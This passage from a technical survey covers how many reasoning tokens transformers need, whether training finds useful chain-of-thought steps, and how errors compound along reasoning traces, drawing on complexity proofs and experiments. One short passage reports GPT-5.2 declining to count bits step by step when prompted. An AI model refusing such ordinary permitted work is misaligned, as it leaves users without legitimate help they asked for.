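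The last lower bound is also proportional to the length of the input, because the input lists each edge as two nodes and each node's name takes about log V bits. Unlike the claim that transformers cannot solve connectivity by answering directly, these lower bounds do not depend on any unproved conjecture.

The proof for parity fixes some input bits at chosen values, much as the 1984 proof about AC0 circuits does. Take a string of 100,000 bits. Fixing 10,000 of them in the right way makes the attention heads attend to the fixed bits, so that every vector inside the network depends on only a few of the 90,000 bits that are still free. Suppose each new token of the trace then depends on at most 500 free bits. Fixing those 500 makes the token the same for all the remaining inputs. A trace of 100 tokens therefore requires fixing at most 50,000 bits, which settles the trace and the answer while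 40,000 bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer is wrong for half of the remaining inputs. With these illustrative numbers, the trace needs at least 180 tokens to depend on all 90,000 free bits, and the requirement grows in proportion to the string's length.

A head that reads one position at a time can sometimes solve a problem in one pass even when every bit can affect the answer. To compute the AND of n bits, for example, one head can check for a 0 anywhere in the string, which settles the answer. Amiri and colleagues show that any yes-or-no problem solvable by an automaton with a fixed number of states needs either no written steps or a number proportional to n.

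A linear lower bound on trace length still allows the trace to shrink by a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 bits, keeping only every k-th running parity in the trace, and the models succeeded for k up to about 3. On the median task, models always succeeded when they wrote the full sorted half but sometimes failed when they skipped every other number.

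### Limiting the information instead of the depth

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models it tested did no better than guessing at whether a 200-bit string had more 1s than 0s when answering directly. According to circuit theory, this problem, called majority, should be trivial for a transformer, since one majority gate solves it. Models were also much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most of the reviews were positive.

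Schnabel and colleagues suggest that only a little information reaches the last position accurately in one pass. Their model of this limit is the bounded attention prefix oracle, or bounded-attention model for short. It cuts the text at some point into an earlier and a later part. To produce the next token, the machine can use all of the later part, but only two things cross the cut:

- a summary of a bits, which the machine computes from the earlier part alone, because the mask hides everything after it;
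- b tokens from the earlier part, which attention selects by scoring each token separately in the light of the later part.

The numbers a and b stay fixed as the input grows, and the machine must be correct for every position of the cut. It may compute any function of what it receives.

Parity is easy under these rules because one bit can summarise the earlier part. Looking up an item requires attending to only one token. Majority needs a running count of 1s, which takes about log n bits, so no fixed a is enough for a single pass.

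### Why majority needs a linear trace

Tomlinson and colleagues apply the same limits to every token of a trace. They define a problem's token complexity as the number of tokens the best such machine writes on its worst input of length n. The machine may be different for each n. Its vocabulary may grow only in proportion to the input's vocabulary, because otherwise a single token could store a count of any size.

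The proof for majority builds two inputs with opposite answers that the machine cannot distinguish at any point in its reasoning. Suppose the summary has two bits and attention selects three tokens. The later part of the input is five bits long. The earlier part consists of five free bits and padding with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so only ten bits affect the answer.

The free bits can contain five, four, three, two or one 1s. A two-bit summary has only four values, so two of these five versions must have the same summary. Suppose they are the versions with four 1s and two 1s. If the later part is 1 1 0 0 0, the first input has six 1s among the ten bits that matter and the second has four, so only the first has a majority of 1s.

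The padding prevents the machine from telling the inputs apart by attending to the free bits. For any later part, the attention function assigns a score to every possible token at every position. The proof puts padding wherever these scores are highest, so the three selected tokens are always padding, which is identical in both inputs. Each token that the machine writes joins the later part and can redirect its attention, so the proof adds more padding for each one, using at most three 0s and three 1s each time. The proof does this for all four summaries and all five later parts, which takes at most 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 padding tokens for every token of the trace.

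The machine now receives the same summary, selected tokens and later part for both inputs, so it writes the same first token. The same reasoning applies to each later token, so it gives both inputs the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. An input of 12,010 bits has room for enough padding to make any trace of up to 100 tokens insufficient, and an input ten times as long can do the same for traces about ten times as long. Because a and b are unknown for real models, the proof establishes how the trace has to grow with input length but not how long it must be for a particular input.

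### Triplets, graphs and pointers

The same method covers two other problems. In triplet matching, the task is to decide whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of a given m. The proof uses a + 1 possible last numbers and, for each one, a pair that completes a match with it. Including or leaving out each pair gives 2^(a+1) different lists, twice as many as there are summaries, so two lists must share a summary. Those two lists differ in at least one pair, and the last number that goes with that pair gives them opposite answers.

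For reachability in a directed graph, the proof uses 2a + 4 separate paths, where a is the number of bits in the summary, and swaps connections between them at one stage, which changes where the paths end. With a two-bit summary there are eight paths. At some stage at least four connections are not padding, and these can be arranged in 24 ways. There are only four possible summaries, so some arrangements must share one.

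The table compares the floors with the shortest traces that Tomlinson and colleagues constructed, again without constant factors.

| Problem | Tokens required | Constructed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n bits | n | n log n |
| Triplet matching on n numbers | n | n |
| Reachability with n nodes and m edges | m | n² |

The majority trace contains the running count in binary after each bit. At practical lengths, a real model's vocabulary can express a count as a single token, so the log n factor would be barely noticeable. For each number in the list, the triplets trace gives the partner it would need and then whether attention finds that partner. The reachability trace repeats its list of nodes to visit for each node explored. Its length matches the lower bound for dense graphs, where m is close to n², but is much longer than the bound for sparse graphs.

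In pointer chasing, a long input can require only a short trace. A bounded-attention machine cannot answer directly if the number of pointers to follow grows with the list, even slowly. If it writes out its steps, it needs only one token per pointer, so following 20 pointers through a list of a million entries takes 20 tokens.

### The copying loophole

The bounded-attention model in its original form has a serious flaw because it allows any yes-or-no problem to be solved with at most n + 1 tokens, including problems that no computer program can solve. The machine first copies out the whole input, with a divider between the input and the copy. Wherever the cut falls, one side then contains the complete input. Since the machine may compute anything from what it has on either side, it can compute the answer there and pass it across as a single bit.

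Tomlinson and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter version, in which the machine must be able to compute the summary under the same limits. A summary of "the first copy and a quarter of the second" must now also be correct for earlier cuts, including one through the middle of the first copy, where neither side has the full input. They constructed the traces in the table under these rules. The lower bounds apply to both versions, because adding restrictions to a machine cannot reduce the number of tokens it needs.

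The loophole also limits the masking proof, which applies to the original machine. That machine never needs more than about n tokens for a yes-or-no question, so the proof cannot establish a lower bound above that. It is still unknown whether any problem needs more than linearly many tokens in the stricter version.

### Parity and majority as a test

Parity and majority are useful for comparing these theories because the theories give different token counts for them. Tracking five objects through n rearrangements distinguishes the theories further. The entries give the number of written tokens each problem requires under each theory.

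| Theory of a single pass | Parity | Majority | Tracking five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 circuits | none | none | more than log n, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| Heads that read one position | about n | about n | about n |
| Bounded attention | none | about n | none |

The entry for majority in the second row follows from the general theorem of Amiri and colleagues. If a short trace were enough, fixing a small share of the bits could settle the answer. Fixing 40% of the bits never settles a majority, so a short trace is not enough.

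The TC0 result assumes that attention can count exactly, so under it majority requires no reasoning tokens. The failures on 200 bits show that this assumption is too strong for trained models.

Hard attention can overstate how many reasoning tokens a problem requires. Parity needs a linear number of written steps under hard attention, but a softmax transformer with enough precision needs none. The linear bound still fits much practical experience, since transformers learn parity poorly on long strings unless they write steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other form of attention allows shorter-than-linear traces that training can find.

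The bounded-attention model limits information but not computation. Parity is easy in this model because only one bit has to pass from the earlier part of the input to the later part, and the model doesn't count the work of computing that bit. The clearest example of what this omits is tracking the arrangement of five objects. There are 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to record the current one, and the model requires no reasoning tokens even though the problem is NC1-complete.

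Experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* go against the bounded-attention model on this point. The paper trained small transformers to answer directly, with the correct arrangement after every move as a training signal. The task used only the 60 of the 120 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Two-layer models broke down at 16 moves and four-layer models at 64, while eight-layer models still scored 89% at 64. The number of layers set the limit here, as the circuit theory would suggest.

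None of the three theories gives a strict lower bound on reasoning tokens for real transformers, because each one simplifies the transformer. The case that a problem needs many tokens is strongest for problems that are hard under all three theories, such as reachability.

### What GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote

Tomlinson and colleagues tested their three problems on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced with newer models. The inputs had between 5 and 101 items, and each setting used 250 cases with a yes answer and 250 with a no answer.

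Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect at every effort level, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. Gemini used far more, between 8,000 and 9,000 tokens for 101 items on majority and triplet matching, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. On problems that are easy according to the theory, GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens. Its token use levelled off for finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two strings are equal, but kept rising for finding the last even number.

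Linear growth is only weak evidence of a minimum token requirement, because a model may write more than it needs. Limiting the trace's length is a more direct test. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, accuracy on triplets and reachability fell as the inputs grew. With 200 words, it stayed nearly perfect up to 101 items, or about two words per item. Gemini's internal reasoning on triplets used more than 80 tokens per item, so the models' usual traces are far longer than any minimum.

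The Majority result in this test was inconclusive. The model often went straight to a wrong total, and even when prompted to count one bit at a time, it sometimes replied that it could not provide step-by-step counting. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of OpenAI's efforts to keep internal reasoning private. GPT-5.2 had solved the same problem with its internal reasoning on, so the poor scores do not show that it was unable to count.

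Schnabel and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in older models. Reasoning limited to 250 words helped GPT-4o and its contemporaries only modestly on the hard problems, while o3, which had no limit, did extremely well and sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

### A threshold for each question

These results concern problems that come in any size. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) proposes a similar idea for single questions. Its token complexity hypothesis is that, for a given model, each question has a minimum number of reasoning tokens, and the model answers correctly if and only if its trace is at least that long, whatever the style.

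Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the questions of three mathematics benchmarks under 31 prompts. Some prompts asked for bullet points, some for bad grammar or Chinese, and others limited the number of words. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly when its reasoning trace had more than about 53 tokens and incorrectly when it was shorter, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts.

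The style of the reasoning mattered much less than its length. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored 42% when it gave only the answer, 81% with an ordinary step-by-step trace averaging 586 tokens, and 79% when told to ignore grammar, which shortened the trace to 189 tokens. Across all models and benchmarks, a token threshold for each question correctly predicted whether an answer was right in 90% to 97% of cases.

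That figure somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same 31 answers they then used it to classify, and a threshold automatically fits any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. They also note that the hypothesis covers only reasonable traces, since a hundred blank spaces would not help, and that they tested it only on mathematics.

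The threshold also depends on the model, not only on the question. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar accuracy, 95% and 97%, but their average thresholds were 42 and 18 tokens. The stronger model could do more in each forward pass. This is compatible with the linear lower bounds, which determine how the required number of tokens grows with the input but not how many tokens each item needs.

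### How far a trace can shrink

Lee and colleagues found that telling models to "be concise" shortened their traces on the benchmark questions by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. If every trace had stopped exactly at its threshold, the models could have reached their best accuracy with 2.6 to 11 times fewer tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning used. No practical method could do quite that well, because it would have to know each threshold in advance.

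Methods for compressing traces usually report savings of this kind, as a percentage on a fixed set of questions. A linear lower bound allows such savings, but it means that no fixed number of tokens is enough for every input size. If triplet matching needs at least one token for every ten numbers, a model trained to stop after 1,000 tokens must fail on some lists of more than 10,000 numbers. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore recommend testing compression on problems whose size can vary. When the number of tokens required grows slowly with input size, as in pointer chasing with few pointers, a model that writes one step per input item could make its trace much shorter.

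*Ceiling of a Task* gives a limit that covers typical inputs as well as the worst ones. Unless TC0 = NC1, a model that writes a constant number of tokens can do no better than guessing on long enough random sequences of the 60 rearrangements. The paper also shows that a trace adds nothing beyond what a direct answer could achieve if a shallow circuit could have written all of it. Compression can therefore remove steps that do not depend on earlier ones, but it must eventually leave a chain in which each step depends on the one before.

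In practice, compression can fail well before it reaches such a limit. In one experiment, small transformers had to track the rearrangements but write down the result only after every k-th move. Only the models that wrote all n results succeeded, and every model that skipped moves did no better than guessing. Yet four-layer models that answered directly could follow about 30 moves in a single pass, so the network should have been able to combine two moves per token. Training probably failed to find a way to do it.

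## Whether training finds the useful steps

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem with written steps shows only that some setting of its weights would work. Training may never reach that setting, and a model that learns the steps on short problems may fail on longer ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes a substantial gap between what transformers can express and what they can learn. Learning theory gives good reasons to expect that steps help training, but this depends heavily on where the steps come from.

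### Why answers alone can teach nothing

Parity is easy to learn when it covers every bit, because a model can count all the ones. In a harder version that learning theorists use, each example is a string of d bits labelled with the parity of a fixed group of k of them. The learner has to work out which bits are in the group.

There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible groups of 32 bits among 64. Suppose a model has found 31 of the 32 bits. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parity of the other 31 matches the label only half the time, the same as guessing. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average error, but here a nearly correct group gives no lower error than a completely wrong one. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that simple networks need at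 least about d^(k−1) gradient steps to learn the parity of a group of k bits out of d. For 64 bits, that is about 4,000 steps for a group of three and 4 trillion for a group of eight.

Written steps remove this obstacle. If the training examples include the running parity of the hidden bits, each value depends on only two earlier tokens, the previous value and one new bit. There are only a few thousand possible pairs, and the right one predicts the next value every time.

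Each label is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the group from roughly d examples. Gradient descent misses the group because it uses only averages over many examples. Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, and the running time of the best known algorithm for that case grows almost exponentially with d, according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026).

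### One gradient step with the steps supplied

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves both sides of this contrast. Its negative theorem covers any model whose gradients are not too large, when the hidden group makes up a fixed share of the d input bits and each gradient may contain a small worst-case error. With exponentially many examples, a model trained for any polynomial number of gradient steps does not do meaningfully better than one that always outputs zero. With about d^(11+ε) examples, for any ε > 0, the theorem guarantees only that training takes more than roughly d^(ε/4) steps, a much weaker barrier.

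In the positive theorem, a one-layer transformer writes the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then keeps combining the results in pairs until it reaches the answer. A single gradient step on about d^(2+ε) examples is enough to learn this. Training must use teacher forcing, where the model reads the correct earlier values at each position instead of its own.

One step is enough because the right pair scores far higher than the wrong ones. A pair's score is the number of examples in which its parity matches the next value, minus the number in which it doesn't. Over 100,000 examples, the right pair scores 100,000, while a wrong pair matches about half the time and typically scores within a few hundred of zero.

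The theorem's assumptions make learning much easier. The feedforward layer can already compute the parity of two bits, and attention depends only on position, so the model only has to learn which two positions to use at each step. Whoever writes the training traces must also know the hidden group.

Kim and Suzuki tested the idea on 64-bit strings with 32 hidden bits and 100,000 examples. Their direct model ran the same transformer on its own output 31 times, which gave it plenty of serial computation, but it was trained only on the final answer and its error did not fall. A model trained on the steps while reading its own early attempts at them got better at the steps but never learned the answer. A model trained with teacher forcing solved the problem, as did one that held back the later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

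### Globality: how much of the input a step needs

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to other problems with a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that give usable information about the answer to a learner that already knows how often each token occurs in the input. The definition assumes these counts are known because a transformer can easily obtain them. For the parity of a hidden group of k bits, where k is at most half the string's length, the globality degree is k. It falls to two when the trace includes running parities.

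The paper's main example is a graph of 2n nodes arranged in one ring or two equal rings. The model must decide whether two given nodes are connected. In the one-ring case, the two nodes sit on opposite sides. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters could not learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7, although such a graph has only 14 edges. When the trace followed the ring node by node, the globality fell to three and the model learned the task easily.

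On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, a transformer that answered directly passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. But further tests suggested that it was using shortcuts, such as how many edges each node had, instead of following paths.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the task's globality stays constant as inputs grow. They prove the "only if" part for one variant of the ring task, assuming random starting weights and gradients averaged over the whole distribution of examples. The proof also covers models that can write a scratchpad but get feedback only on the final answer, so a scratchpad alone does not remove the limit.

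The theorem is about training from scratch, so it doesn't conflict with the success of reasoning models, which companies train largely by rewarding correct answers. A model such as DeepSeek-R1 starts with a great deal of written reasoning in its training data, so some of its attempts already succeed and the reward can make them more common. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simple version of this process, in which a linear model learns parity from a mixture of long demonstrations that show the steps and short ones that don't. It proves a negative result for learning from the demonstrations alone and a positive one after reinforcement learning that rewards correct chains.

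### How many examples learning needs

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many examples a learner needs, regardless of the training method. It treats a language model as a rule that picks the next token, applied T times, with the last token as the answer. The learner knows only that the rule belongs to some class. The size of the class is measured by its VC dimension, v, the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

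"A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought" proves that a learner may need about v × T examples if it sees only answers, but only about v × log T if it sees whole traces. Here T is the number of tokens in a trace, and v is the VC dimension of the class of next-token rules, a measure of how rich that class is. With v = 100 and traces of 1,000 tokens, that is about 100,000 examples against 1,000, ignoring constants and the factors for accuracy. Traces help because the same weights produce every token, so a trace of 1,000 tokens shows the same rule at work 1,000 times.

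Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with traces the number of examples need not grow with the length T, although their bound includes an extra factor that can be large for some classes. They also showed that with answers alone, the number of examples can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) then settled the question for traces, showing that learning to write a long trace is no harder in terms of examples than learning to predict one token, even though a single wrong token makes the whole trace wrong.

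The method behind that last result takes far too much computation to use. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) matches that result for two-token vocabularies with a simple algorithm, which trains several models on random resamples of the traces and takes a majority vote on each token. For traces of 1,000 tokens and 99% confidence, 18 models are enough. On most problems the majority is right at every step, even though different models make mistakes at different steps. A single model that fits all the training traces can need more examples as T grows.

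Learning from traces can also take far less computing time than learning from answers alone. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that write 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits passes a threshold. Linear programming can find a suitable rule from traces in polynomial time. About d² examples with only the answers contain enough information, but no polynomial-time method can learn to predict the answers from them unless constant-depth majority circuits are easy to learn, which would break RSA encryption. They also constructed a class of rules that can simulate any Turing machine. The number of traces needed to learn it depends on the size of the machine's program and hardly at all on its running time.

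All these theorems assume that one rule in the class produced every training trace, and most also assume that the learner can find a rule that fits all the traces. Gradient descent on a real transformer may not find one. The theorems also assume that test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, with the same T, so the guarantees do not cover longer problems.

### Carrying the steps to longer problems

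Length generalization means succeeding on problems longer than those in training. Abbe and colleagues' ring task shows how it can fail. They trained a model on 24-node graphs with six-step paths, and it soon scored perfectly on new graphs of that kind, but it failed on graphs of the same size with 12-step paths. Each new step could attend to all the earlier ones, and the model had overfitted to the number of steps it saw in training.

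Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, masks everything except the question and the latest state, and renumbers the positions so that every step looks like the first. The model then has only one update rule to learn. It handled the longer paths. On parity, models trained on strings of up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed. On addition, one format extended from 10 digits to 18, and another, with a less natural input format, extended from 4 digits to 26.

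The summarizing Sudoku models relied on the same kind of repetition. Brösamle and Eckstein call this a much easier problem than ordinary length generalization, where large gains are still hard to get reliably, even with careful tuning. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), models trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 were tested on sizes 8 to 10, and success depended much more on the puzzle's structure than on the model's size.

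There may also be a limit in principle on what training can find. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) studies chains of thought that a model can learn in a way that extends to any length. Such chains are limited in what they can compute with a fixed vocabulary, but are Turing-complete with an unlimited one. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a fixed vocabulary, so weights that simulate a Turing machine can exist even if a model would not learn them from short examples.

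### Boule or baguette

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested length generalization on a much larger scale and found that traces can make it worse. They built PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combine variables with "and", "or" and "implies". The model has to decide whether a statement is true whatever the values of its variables. For each statement, a search program wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and included the dead ends from its search.

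The team fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model family, either to write a proof and then the verdict or to give the verdict directly. It trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Both versions did well on new statements whose proof lengths were within the training range.

Tong and colleagues measure a problem's depth by the number of different states in its proof search, and the breadth of a group of problems by the number of different statements of a given size it contains. They compare broad, shallow groups to a boule, a round loaf, and narrow, deep ones to a baguette. The table gives average accuracy on the longer statements for the 32-billion-parameter model, except in the last row, which is for the 7-billion-parameter model.

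| Statements | Shape | Direct answer (%) | With trace (%) | Traces that gave no verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any propositional statement | broad, shallow | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| "implies" only | broad, shallow | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| does p appear in a list joined by "or"? | narrow | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| pigeonhole problems | narrow, deepest | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

The pigeonhole problems are variations on the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. On these problems, direct answers beat traces by up to 50 percentage points. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same reversal between broad and narrow groups.

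Part of the gap on "implies" statements comes from a change in the share of true statements. In training, 99% were true, but among the longer ones only 14% were, and the direct model kept answering "true" too often. If true and false statements count equally, the direct model scores 59% and the trace model between 67% and 70%, so the advantage of traces shrinks from about 42 points to about 10. On pigeonhole statements, direct answers stay well ahead after the same correction, with 90.5% against at most 59.4% for traces. A model that always answered "false" to the pigeonhole statements would have scored 87% without the correction, but the direct model recognised all the true ones and 81% of the false ones.

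The trace models were also trained on far more text, so Tong and colleagues ran a control. They took models that had already learned from proofs and continued training two copies of each, one to write proofs and one to answer directly, with roughly equal amounts of target text. The proof-writing copy still scored higher on the broad statements, 82% to 69% and 57% to 30%. But on pigeonhole problems, where they used a much smaller model, it scored 2% and the direct copy scored 48%. These figures are medians of a few runs that varied a great deal.

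### Why the long traces failed

About half the pigeonhole traces hit the 32,000-token limit before reaching a verdict. That explains much of the gap but probably not all of it, because only 58% of the finished traces on false statements reached the correct verdict. In a separate check of 100 pigeonhole traces, an average of 82% of the steps were valid before the first mistake. None of the 15 traces that ended in "true" contained a valid proof.

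To look for a more general cause, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a simpler task. Given several separate chains of symbols, such as A → B → C, the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. The models were trained on pairs that were close together and tested on pairs further apart. As the number of chains grew, the direct models became less accurate on the distant pairs, while the trace models, which list the whole chain before answering, stayed accurate.

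The advantage reversed on longer chains. Doubling the network's width doubled the longest chain a direct model could learn, but multiplied the trace model's limit by only about 1.4. The trained networks spread their attention almost evenly over the text. When there is a match, the first symbol appears again in the list, so it makes up a fifth of an average over ten symbols but only a fiftieth of an average over 100, which is much harder to detect.

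Tong and colleagues do not claim that this dilution explains the pigeonhole failures, which mainly showed up as traces that did not end. Their models also learned from fixed, formal proofs with yes-or-no answers, whereas reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning, often in ordinary language, and may learn when to stop. The four groups differ in vocabulary, syntax and text length, so the study does not show that depth and breadth alone caused the reversal.

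### What "deep" means in the theorems

According to the complexity theorems, written steps can help most on deep problems, but in PITA, traces did worst on the deepest problems. "Deep" has a different meaning in each case. In the theorems, a deep problem is one that no shallow computation can solve as inputs grow. In PITA, depth is the length of the search program's proof, and a statement with a long proof can have an easy answer.

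The clearest case is the "or" group. The proof works through the list item by item, but the model only has to decide whether p appears in it, and one attention head can check that. The pigeonhole group may also have been easier than its proofs suggest. Its 51,000 statements come from only 36 conditions, written with every possible arrangement of brackets, and moving the brackets within a chain of "and"s or "or"s does not change whether a statement is true. A direct model could therefore learn to recognise the conditions without going through the cases. Tong and colleagues did not test for this.

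Li and colleagues' direct models could mostly only guess when tracking five objects. In PITA, the direct models had learned the training range, which suggests that some shallow method worked there. On the narrow groups, that method kept working as the proofs got longer.

The theorems also assume that the transformer writes every step correctly, however long the trace. Tong and colleagues trained their models on proofs up to the median length, and the models did not learn to do this on the pigeonhole problems. Inductive scratchpads might help, but the proofs in PITA often return to an earlier state after a dead end, and a model that could see only the latest state would not see the one it had to return to. Tong and colleagues think that making long traces more reliable is more feasible than relying on direct answers for problems that are both broad and deep.

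## How errors carry forward along the chain

A trained model sometimes writes a wrong step, and every later pass can then read it. In the running-parity example, one wrong value flips all the values that follow it. Even a small error rate can ruin a long chain this way.

### The compounding formula

Let e be the per-step error rate, the probability that a step is wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The first step is right with probability 1 − e. If it is right, the second is right with probability 1 − e too, so the chance that both are right is (1 − e)². For n steps the chance is

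(1 − e)ⁿ ≈ exp(−en).

Errors do not have to be independent for this to hold, because e covers only what happens while the trace is still correct.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | 10,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model with a tenth of the error rate can write a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success.

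A step can be a line of working, a move in a puzzle or a single token. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) applies the argument about accumulating errors to tokens. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a model has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Lawsen disputes that this makes failure inevitable, and credits the argument to *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on the limits of transformers. One task in that paper was to pick numbers from a list, no two of them adjacent, to make the largest possible sum. *A model of errors in transformers* repeated the task with the algorithm written out in the prompt. Accuracy still fell as the list grew, following the curve expected from accumulating random errors.

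The formula assumes that the answer needs every step, that the model never repairs a mistake, and that the error rate stays constant.

### Traces that survive wrong steps

One illegal move invalidates a puzzle solution, but much written reasoning can contain errors and still lead to a correct result. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the reasoning of coding agents, models that read and edit software over many steps. An AI assessor judged 8,540 of 76,537 claims about the task (11.2%) to be false. If a repair required 50 such claims to all be true, it would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The newer models in the study made more false claims than their predecessors (60% more for DeepSeek and 130% more for Qwen) but still completed considerably more tasks. A false claim does no harm if it concerns a part of the program that the agent never touches.

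A trace can also contain more steps than the problem requires, and each extra step is another chance for error. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 8,000 long traces written by DeepSeek-R1, then gave them arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. The answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. Training on more traces gradually reversed the loss. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to errors accumulating in the longer answers, but the training may also have made individual steps worse, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

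### Backtracking

A model can go back and correct its own mistakes, which researchers call backtracking. If it corrects a share r of them before they do harm, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r). With e = 1% and r = 90%, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 0.004% to 37%.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well reasoning models do this by putting faults into the traces of nine open models. They cut each trace at one of five points, changed the last step (or, in one condition, reworded everything so far), and let the same model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

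In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original (the answer is 64). The experimenters inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than that number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the fault. Early faults did more damage than late ones, and larger models recovered more often. With faults 30% of the way through the trace, the pass rate was 65% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94% for one with 8 billion and 99% for QwQ, which has 32 billion. QwQ passed 97% of the time when it continued the smallest model's damaged traces, so the ability to recover depends mainly on the model that continues the trace.

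Recovery takes extra tokens. The table shows how much longer the traces became, leaving out the inserted text itself.

| Change to the trace | Qwen distilled from R1, 1.5 billion | Same family, 14 billion | QwQ, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a correct step by another model | +14% | +1% | +8% |
| a wrong step | +32% | +10% | +16% |
| a false mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| the start of unrelated reasoning | +146% | +22% | +35% |
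| random characters | +111% | +6% | +6% |
| an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +54% | +167% |
| everything so far reworded | −37% | −62% | −44% |

Rewording preserved the meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the faults did. It seems to have removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces express doubt, but after rewording about 8% did, even in the part the model wrote afterwards. Adding "Wait" after a fault raised the pass rate on logic problems by 20 points when the fault was an early stretch of unrelated reasoning, but it helped by less than one point when the fault was a wrong step.

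These results probably overstate how well models repair their own mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and a different model wrote the wrong steps. A model's own mistake had a high enough probability under that model to be generated, so it may be harder for the model to detect later. In the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors often start early and that the steps built on them make sense locally. Sometimes the model could still reach the right answer from the same point.

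Recovery rates are much lower in studies of natural failures. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models reach the right answer after a detectable failure in their reasoning. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models did so 23% of the time, two to three times as often as ordinary models. On a logic test that rewards pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models.

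Small models can do badly when faults are planted in their chain of thought. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models. The small ones lost 50–60% of their accuracy when an arithmetic mistake was inserted. Leaving out steps led to a 15% loss. Larger models resisted some faults better, but size helped little with mistakes in units.

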